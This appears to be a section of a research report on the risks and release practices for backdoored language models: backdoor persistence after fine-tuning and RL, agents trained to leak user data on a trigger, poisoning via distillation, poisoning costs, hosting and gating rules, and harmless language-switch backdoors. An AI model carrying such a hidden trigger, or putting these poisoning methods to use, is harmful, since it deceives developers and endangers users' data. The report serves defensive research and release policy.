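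Further training can make a backdoored model's history even harder to see. The Hugging Face user ksw1 published a model whose card has no warning and doesn't say whether the backdoor is still there. The only clue is the name of the model it came from, which includes the words "sleeper agent". Another user, nlpett, uploaded an adapter whose name mentions sleeper agents and election misinformation, but its card lists little beyond the developer, licence and base model.

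In all these cases, a name still hints at the backdoor, and there is no evidence that anyone deployed the models by mistake. A copy without such a hint would be much harder to find, so the visible cases may understate the problem.

Copies of a model can spread without anyone judging their contents. Garcia and colleagues found that people made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each uncensored model, and that three accounts produced 52% of those copies. One of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, only a small part of them uncensored. Bulk conversion like this could easily copy a model backdoored for research.

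Garcia and colleagues conclude that taking down an original model hardly affects its availability. This is plausible, but their example is weak evidence for it. An account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after they had collected their data. They state that downstream copies persist, but they don't report how many they found.

The backdoor may survive if a developer trains a copy of the model further. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained tool-using and web-browsing AI agents to leak user data when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and 100% on the other.

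Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. In another test, three passes of GRPO on clean tasks raised an agent's ordinary success rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate stayed at almost 100%. A developer who tracked only the ordinary success rate would have seen the model steadily improve and missed the backdoor.

Those results may not apply to every backdoor. The agents in the fine-tuning test had learned from data with a quarter or half of the examples poisoned. Researchers replicating *Sleeper Agents* removed the backdoor from a Cadenza Labs model with ordinary fine-tuning, and Sanderson and colleagues suppressed an SFT backdoor with clean DPO or PPO. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't know which outcome to expect.

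### Reusing the attack code

Code published with a paper could help someone poison another developer's training data, which would harm that developer and the people who use the resulting model. The attacker would need access to the data, for example as an annotator, and the developer would have to train on the altered examples without noticing them.

The code for the basic label-flipping attack helps an attacker very little, because getting access to the preference data is much harder than writing a script to alter it. Sanderson and colleagues similarly argue that each part of their own attack was already well known, and that explaining how the parts interact helps defenders more than attackers, who can use the known techniques separately.

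This reasoning fits poorly with the paper's main PPO result, that two attacks can work together even if each fails alone. That result is useful to an attacker who reads the paper, whether or not the code is public.

Experience with uncensored models also shows that convenient code can increase the use of a method that is already public. Researchers described a leading way of suppressing refusals in 2024, but using it took some technical knowledge until a tool reduced the work to one command in late 2025. Garcia and colleagues report that new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month before the tool to 338 a month afterwards.

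In the first month, people made 132 models with the tool, or 55.5% of the total. The remaining 106 or so slightly exceeded the earlier monthly average, so the tool seems to have added to production instead of just replacing older methods. Some of the later growth might have happened anyway.

Feedback poisoning is unlikely to spread in the same way, because a person who wants an uncensored model can modify a downloaded copy without access to anyone else's data. But code that automatically selects the most effective examples, or trains a backdoor to evade a detector, would save an attacker much more work than a label-flipping script would.

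Some authors have deliberately made replication easier. In the guide *How to train your own “Sleeper Agents”*, one of the researchers behind the Anthropic paper provided training data for one type of backdoor and encouraged others to repeat the work on different models. Investigators do not appear to have traced any documented attack on a developer's preference data to published research code.

### Training on a backdoored model's answers

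Developers often train one model on another's answers. If the model that produced the answers has a backdoor, the model trained on them might learn it, and the trained model's developer might never know that the original model was involved.

This is unlikely to happen by accident if the trigger is rare, because a normal set of questions would produce almost no poisoned answers. Someone would have to include the trigger on purpose, and the second developer would have to keep those examples.

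A trigger based on a common topic is riskier. Any question about AI triggers the backdoor in the BenchDoor version of Pythia, so a developer who collected a broad set of the model's answers would accidentally include some poisoned ones.

Boisvert and colleagues provide the closest evidence for this danger, although their "teacher" model had no backdoor. They planted hidden instructions in web pages and tool outputs, which led the teacher to leak data while producing training examples. They then trained smaller models on those examples. When the hidden instructions appeared again, the smaller models leaked data in 100% of tasks on one benchmark and about 92% on the other. Without this training, the rates were 17% and 41%.

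Filtering did not solve the problem. The best filter on the web data caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples, leaving more than 370. In a separate test of direct poisoning, 225 examples were enough for the attack to start working.

In the experiment, a second model learned hidden behaviour from a first model's outputs, even at poisoning rates of 2.3% to 5%. This doesn't show how often the same thing would happen with a released research model, where someone would usually have to supply the trigger.

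### Releasing code but not weights

SPY Lab released its models, data and code. Sanderson and colleagues released only their code and state that they kept the models in isolated environments. They give no separate reason for withholding the weights, but one may be that their Llama 3 and Qwen3 models are newer than SPY Lab's LLaMA-2 models, so people would be more likely to use a stray copy.

Other groups release less. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It comes without poisoned models, poisoned data or automated attack code.

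| | Weights, data and code | Code only | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SPY Lab's competition suite | Sanderson and colleagues | *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* |
| Test a defence on the original models | Yes | No | No |
| Repeat the training | Yes | Yes, after rebuilding the data | Only by writing new code |
| Original weights can circulate without a warning | Yes | No, unless they leak | No, unless they leak |
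| Work left for a skilled attacker | Almost none | A training run | Writing the code, then a training run |

Withholding the weights does little to stop a determined attacker when the code is public. The datasets that Sanderson and colleagues started from are also public. Under the assumptions of the training grid described earlier, training an 8B model takes about 3.5 H100-hours with SFT and DPO, or about 20 with SFT, a reward model and PPO. At the price implied by the competition's grants, the DPO pipeline would cost roughly 35 to 55 Swiss francs and the PPO pipeline 200 to 300. An attacker would also need some skill and might have to repeat failed runs, but the cost would still be low.

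Withholding a backdoored model hurts researchers more than attackers, because an attacker can use any backdoor that works, while someone checking a published result needs the model that produced it. For example, Sanderson and colleagues' PPO results probably contain a labelling mistake. An outsider with the weights could run the test prompts to find out which model the success rates belong to. Otherwise, they would have to retrain the models, and a different result might only reflect a different training run.

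Withholding weights protects much better against accidents. Nobody outside the laboratory can rename, merge or deploy an unreleased checkpoint, or unknowingly train on its answers. Someone who rebuilds the model from code at least knows that it has a backdoor, though the copy could later lose its label.

When an older open model already has many uncensored versions, the research benefits of releasing a backdoored version probably outweigh the small added risk of misuse, provided that it stays labeled as backdoored. The case for withholding is stronger when the base model is current enough that people might use a copy in a product. Withholding the code too makes most sense for methods that are hard to reproduce from a description, such as those that search for the best examples to poison.

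## Hosting, restricted access and safer forms of release

A backdoored model is safer while its warning stays attached, but the researchers who write the warning do not control the hosting site or the people who download the model. SPY Lab and the BackdoorLLM team both use Hugging Face, which sets rules for uploads and gives publishers some tools for restricting access.

### Hugging Face's rules and takedowns

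The Hugging Face content policy online in October 2026 dates from April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record by the independent monitoring service ConductAtlas. The clause closest to backdoors, which appears in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that transmits or generates malicious code, such as trojans. A trojan here is a malicious program, though machine-learning researchers often use the word for a backdoor in a model. Hugging Face can act immediately against clear violations, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

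The clause does not mention hidden behaviour in a model's weights. It probably covers a model that adds malware to a user's code when triggered, but it is unclear how it applies to one that stops refusing harmful requests. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face may also moderate content outside its listed categories. A research group can't tell from the rules alone whether a release will stay online, so it should ask Hugging Face before uploading.

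Another clause, which ConductAtlas labels as applying to Australian users, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The clause matters for the kind of backdoor SPY Lab studies because a single trigger is meant to work on any request. A narrower payload would make the duty easier to meet.

To report a model on Hugging Face, a user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report then opens a public discussion. Later visitors can see the complaint, which helps if a copy of the model has lost its warning, but a user who quotes the trigger in the report makes it public.

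Staff can also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Hugging Face employee no-mad flagged a hosted app whose gallery broke the content policy. The owner could still edit the page, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once the owner fixed the problem. A research group could ask staff to treat an unlabelled copy of its model the same way, so that the copy would be reinstated with a warning.

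In more serious cases, Hugging Face can remove content or suspend an account. Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure, and the company can disable a model after receiving a valid notice, according to ConductAtlas. If the uploader sends a valid counter-notice, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action. For other disputes, the European Union's Digital Services Act lets an uploader who disputes the company's response go to a certified outside body, according to ConductAtlas.

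These procedures depend on someone noticing the problem. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) describes a test by the group AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nude images without any attempt to bypass safeguards. Moderators are even less likely to notice a model that, unlike these tools, misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

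### Gates and labels

A publisher can gate a model, which requires users to log in and share their username and email address before downloading it. The default setting approves every request automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Under manual approval, the publisher decides on each request and can ask for details such as the user's employer and purpose.

A publisher who wants to check those details more thoroughly must do so outside the platform. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, it had people apply on its own website. Approval always goes to an individual, so a laboratory can't obtain access once for all its members.

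Publishers can withdraw access at any time, but this only prevents further downloads. The list of approved users, which publishers can download as a report, may be more useful. If a group found a fault in a released model, like the one in AuditBench's KTO data, it could email everyone who had requested access.

A gate can also block users with IP addresses in the European Union, but this would be a poor way to control a backdoored model. It would keep out honest researchers at European universities, while an attacker could hide their location with a proxy, even though Hugging Face's rules forbid using one to get around restrictions.

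Publishers mostly choose their own labels. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, but it warns about sensitive content, not hidden behaviour. A standard tag for backdoored research models would be more useful, because commercial hosts and conversion tools could check for it automatically. Li and colleagues put the payload, the base model and the attack in each model's name. The name is a sensible place for a warning, since people who copy a model often keep part of its name.

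### Safe files and unsafe behaviour

A downloaded model can contain code that attacks the user's computer, or it can load safely and then give harmful answers. Hugging Face's scanners look for malicious code.

The main concern is pickle, a Python file format that was long the default for weights saved with PyTorch, the library many researchers use to train models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include importing a function and running it. An attacker can hide code in the file that runs when someone loads the model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a check that reads these instructions without running them, lists the functions they import and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that the check is not foolproof.

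Hugging Face also runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone changes a repository. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, users see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the owner to remove the file. According to the older pickle page, the antivirus program ClamAV misses pickle attacks, but Cisco has since updated ClamAV to detect risks in model files and uses it to scan every public file on the site.

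Code inside a model file is not always malicious, so scanners can raise false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes another tool, from the security company JFrog, that is meant to reduce them. Trail of Bits warned in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download public models have little or no protection against malicious files, even with several scanners in place.

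The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no executable code. The research group EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits (2023) to look for security flaws in the software that reads and writes these files, and two consultants reviewed it for a week.

None of these measures addresses feedback poisoning. DPO and PPO change a model's weights, which are data, not code. A clean model and its poisoned version can have weight arrays with the same names and sizes, and both can be valid safetensors files. A "safe file" badge would be accurate for both, but a user might take it as a judgement about the model's answers.

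Signed uploads have a similar limit. A signature shows which account published a file, so it might have helped a careful user notice that PoisonGPT did not come from EleutherAI. But it would not help if the real developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned preference pairs.

A host could scan model weights for backdoors, but false alarms would be a serious problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would flag 10,000 of every million clean models. Existing tests, such as that of Microsoft's scanner on 13 clean models, are far too small to show that a detector's rate is even that low.

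### Other hosts and the law

Other sites can change their rules for reasons unrelated to research. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. A research archive would probably be more stable. Zenodo, which CERN runs, lets researchers restrict access to files while keeping the description and permanent identifier public.

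European regulators have started to look at model hosting. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining the findings about image tools. The Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act and parts of the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2026. The case concerns tools that openly produce illegal images, so it gives little guidance on labelled research models.

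The AI Act also puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Poisoning Llama 3 8B through PPO would take about 20 H100-hours, or roughly $3\times10^{19}$ operations. Meta used about $7\times10^{23}$ operations to train the original, so the poisoning would use about 1/8,000 of the threshold amount.

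Computer-crime law could still apply to someone who publishes a backdoored model to attack its users. ConductAtlas links Hugging Face's ban on malicious code to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act. A clear label and a record of the research purpose would help distinguish a research release from an attack, but they don't guarantee that courts in every country would treat the release as lawful.

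### How restrictions fail

Removing a model from one site may just move it to another. When Civitai announced its ban, it gave the original uploaders a short period before removing their models. Users organised on Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000. Research backdoors mostly lack such an enthusiastic audience, but one person is enough to make a copy. A group that decides to withdraw a dangerous checkpoint should therefore remove it before announcing the decision.

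A warning in a Hugging Face model card can disappear unnoticed because the card is a separate text file, and someone who converts or compresses the weights can publish the result without it. Researchers can make this less likely by repeating the warning in the model's name, its configuration file and the metadata inside each safetensors file, although some conversion tools may discard the metadata too.

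Hosts could also keep a list of hashes of known backdoored models and check new uploads against it. This would catch an exact copy uploaded under another name, but not a compressed or further trained version, because any change to the file changes its hash.

Licences also fail to prevent misuse. In 2026, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues released a set of interpretability models under a licence that forbids using them, or insights from them, to build models with harmful hidden behaviours. The group can't enforce this against people it can't identify, and anyone can learn many of those insights from the paper without accepting the licence.

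Rando and colleagues set similar terms for the 2024 trigger-finding competition. Participants had to acknowledge that the models could produce explicit, illegal or harmful content and agree to use them only for research. These terms warn honest users and may give the organisers grounds to withdraw access, but they would not stop someone willing to lie.

### When nobody can check the result

Restrictions can also harm research. Publishers on Hugging Face have complete control over access to their gated repositories and can block a user without notice. A researcher who suspects a mistake in a published result may therefore need permission from the people who published it. Manual approval stops working if the person who reviews requests leaves the laboratory, whereas automatic approval continues.

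Deletion is worse, because then nobody can test the original model. It can also be hard to find out what existed. The Hugging Face account of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find hidden triggers, lists no public datasets. This doesn't show that anyone deleted them, since the organisers may have hosted their files elsewhere, but with a permanent record we would know.

A group that restricts access should give a second institution a copy and publish the files' hashes. It should also promise to decide on requests within a stated time, and let the second institution review refusals. If a model is too dangerous to keep sharing, the group could still run test prompts on it for outsiders and report the results.

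### Gaperon and harmless payloads

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a harmless payload. The main example is Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted triggers during pretraining that make a model continue an English text in French or German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 99%. A language identification program can measure the effect without a judge reward model. A person who uses an unlabelled copy by mistake risks little more than an answer in the wrong language.

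A harmless backdoor still has to work. The developers of Apertus, another open model family, added 50 conversations with a trigger for German answers to the pretraining data and repeated them twice. In early tests, the trigger did not work reliably in the released models. Antoun and colleagues suggest there were too few examples.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of Gaperon respond to the triggers. They focused on attention heads, the components that move information between words. For 1,000 English passages, they compared the real trigger with fake ones of the same length. They then replaced the output of one head in the fake-trigger run with its average output in the real-trigger runs, and measured

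$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger}),$$

where $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large $\Delta$ means that the head carries information about the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues used a similar method, without triggers, to find the heads that normally encode the output language.

A comparison of the ten most important heads of each kind found three to six in common, while chance would give almost none. (The overlap was 0.18 to 0.43, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists.) The triggers therefore seem to work largely by activating parts of the model that already control language. A detector that looks only for unusual activity could miss such a backdoor.

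Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller components using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's internal activation vector $x$ as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is its strength and $b$ is a fixed offset. Setting chosen values of $h_j$ to zero shows whether the backdoor depends on those features.

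A component that reveals a backdoor is not necessarily the one to edit. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention layer identified the French trigger perfectly in the test, but removing the selected features there had no effect on the backdoor. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, cut the share of triggered prompts that switched language from 82% to 3% in the best French run and from 92% to zero in a German run.

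Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, to imitate a defender who doesn't know the trigger. Some of the features these autoencoders learned in a middle layer could make the model write French or German. But replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation alone cut triggered switching to 16% for French and zero for German, so the experiment could not show whether the features belonged to the backdoor. Because the backdoor switches the output language, anyone can repeat or improve on such an experiment without handling a model that gives dangerous answers.

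### Is a language switch a good substitute?

Defenders mostly worry about backdoors that override refusals. Lasnier and colleagues regard it as an open question whether these work differently inside the model from the backdoors they studied. Their result makes some similarity plausible, because a trigger that overrides refusals might reuse the components that normally determine whether the model refuses.

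However, even the two language switches in Gaperon behave differently. Strengthening a single feature in a middle layer made the 8-billion-parameter model write French on 89% of prompts that contained no trigger, but the same approach in the same layer almost never produced German. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the heads shared by triggers and ordinary language, German text became much harder for the models to predict, but there was no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

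Both groups link these differences to the training data, which contained much more French than German. If the amount of text in each language matters this much, a payload that safety training discourages could differ even more. *PoisonBench* gives another reason for caution, since it found that a model's resistance to one payload was a poor guide to its resistance to another.

Removal tests are especially likely to mislead. Ordinary safety training rewards refusing harmful requests, so it directly counteracts a backdoor that produces compliance, but it seldom includes examples that discourage an unexpected switch to French. A language backdoor might therefore survive safety training that would remove a jailbreak backdoor, even if it is no more deeply embedded.

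Gaperon's triggers also come from pretraining, not from preference pairs. The studies by Lasnier and Antoun come from one Inria group, some of whose members also helped to build Gaperon, so independent work would be useful. Researchers could test the objection directly by flipping preference pairs to plant a language switch in one set of models and compliance in another, with the same base model, trigger and number of altered pairs. Three DPO runs for each payload would take about 21 H100-hours in total. If detectors and removal methods ranked similarly on both sets, the harmless language-switch models would be good substitutes for the compliance models in tests of those methods.

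Other payloads resemble the dangerous case more closely. BackdoorLLM includes models that refuse ordinary requests when triggered, and these refusals probably involve some of the same components as safety refusals. Researchers could also teach a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as gardening, and plant a trigger that overrides that refusal. This would be structured like a jailbreak but without the dangerous answers, although the new refusal might be easier to override than one from extensive safety training.

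### Other forms of release

For backdoors that must have a harmful payload, researchers can restrict what they share. The options below run from most to least open.

| Form | Check the original result | Study the model's internals | Test a removal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless payload, open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the result may not apply to harmful payloads |
| Gated weights | Approved users | Approved users | Approved users |
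| Adapter without base weights | Users who have the base model | Mostly the change made by training | Users who have the base model |
| Hidden models | Through the organiser | Only as far as the organiser's server allows | Yes, by submitting code |
| Data or code alone | Only by retraining | After retraining | After retraining |

Gating a model's weights preserves almost all of their research value for people who get access. Automatic approval is reasonable for an old model that adds little to what uncensored models already offer. Manual approval makes more sense for a recent base model, if someone has time to answer the requests.

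An adapter contains only the small matrices that LoRA training adds. Releasing it alone offers almost no protection unless access to the base model is also controlled, because anyone can combine the adapter with a public base model. Researchers without the base model could still study the adapter's matrices, for example to see which layers the poisoning changed most. That would be a poor test of detection, since a defender normally has to find the change inside a complete model.

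In sequestered evaluation, the organiser keeps the weights and runs the researchers' code, as NIST did for TrojAI. This suits testing a finished detector better than early research, which often depends on exploring a model and following up surprises. A remote service could allow more exploration. NDIF, the US National Deep Inference Fabric, lets researchers run experiments on the internal activations of large models without hosting the models themselves. A version for backdoored models could log every experiment and limit how much text a user receives. It would need careful design, because a user who reads enough activations may be able to reconstruct the withheld text.

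Data and code alone let others test filters and repeat the training. The Anthropic preference pairs are already public, so researchers can share flipped pairs without adding new harmful text by publishing only the row numbers and a script that swaps the labels and adds a replacement trigger. Poisoned SFT data is harder to share safely because it contains answers that comply with harmful requests. Researchers could publish a version with harmless answers, but others would then be repeating a different attack.

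### Who could maintain a collection

A university laboratory can build a suite but may struggle to maintain it for years. For the 2024 competition, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for $7,000 in prizes as well as compute and travel grants. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, provided the computers used to train the models. Those contributions supported the competition, but a permanent collection also needs someone to answer access requests and correct faults afterwards.

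Public research institutes have more stable staff and computing. The Gaperon studies used French national supercomputers and were funded by the French research agency and a public investment bank. But much of that funding is tied to particular projects, so Inria or a similar institute would need a separate budget for maintenance. NIST has experience running hidden tests for TrojAI, but a collection that relied on one such programme would need a new sponsor when the programme ended.

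Training the models would be fairly cheap. The full training grid, with an allowance for tuning, and 60 more clean models would take about 2,130 H100-hours, or roughly 21,000 to 32,000 Swiss francs at the price implied by the competition's compute grants. A half-time engineer would probably cost more than that every year.

A sensible arrangement would split the work between institutions. Several university groups could train the models, with Hugging Face hosting the public ones and a research archive keeping a second copy. A body such as NIST could hold the hidden models and run the tests, as long as its staff didn't enter their own detectors. Grant-makers could pay for new editions, but the engineer's salary should come from a budget that lasts at least as long as the promised access.
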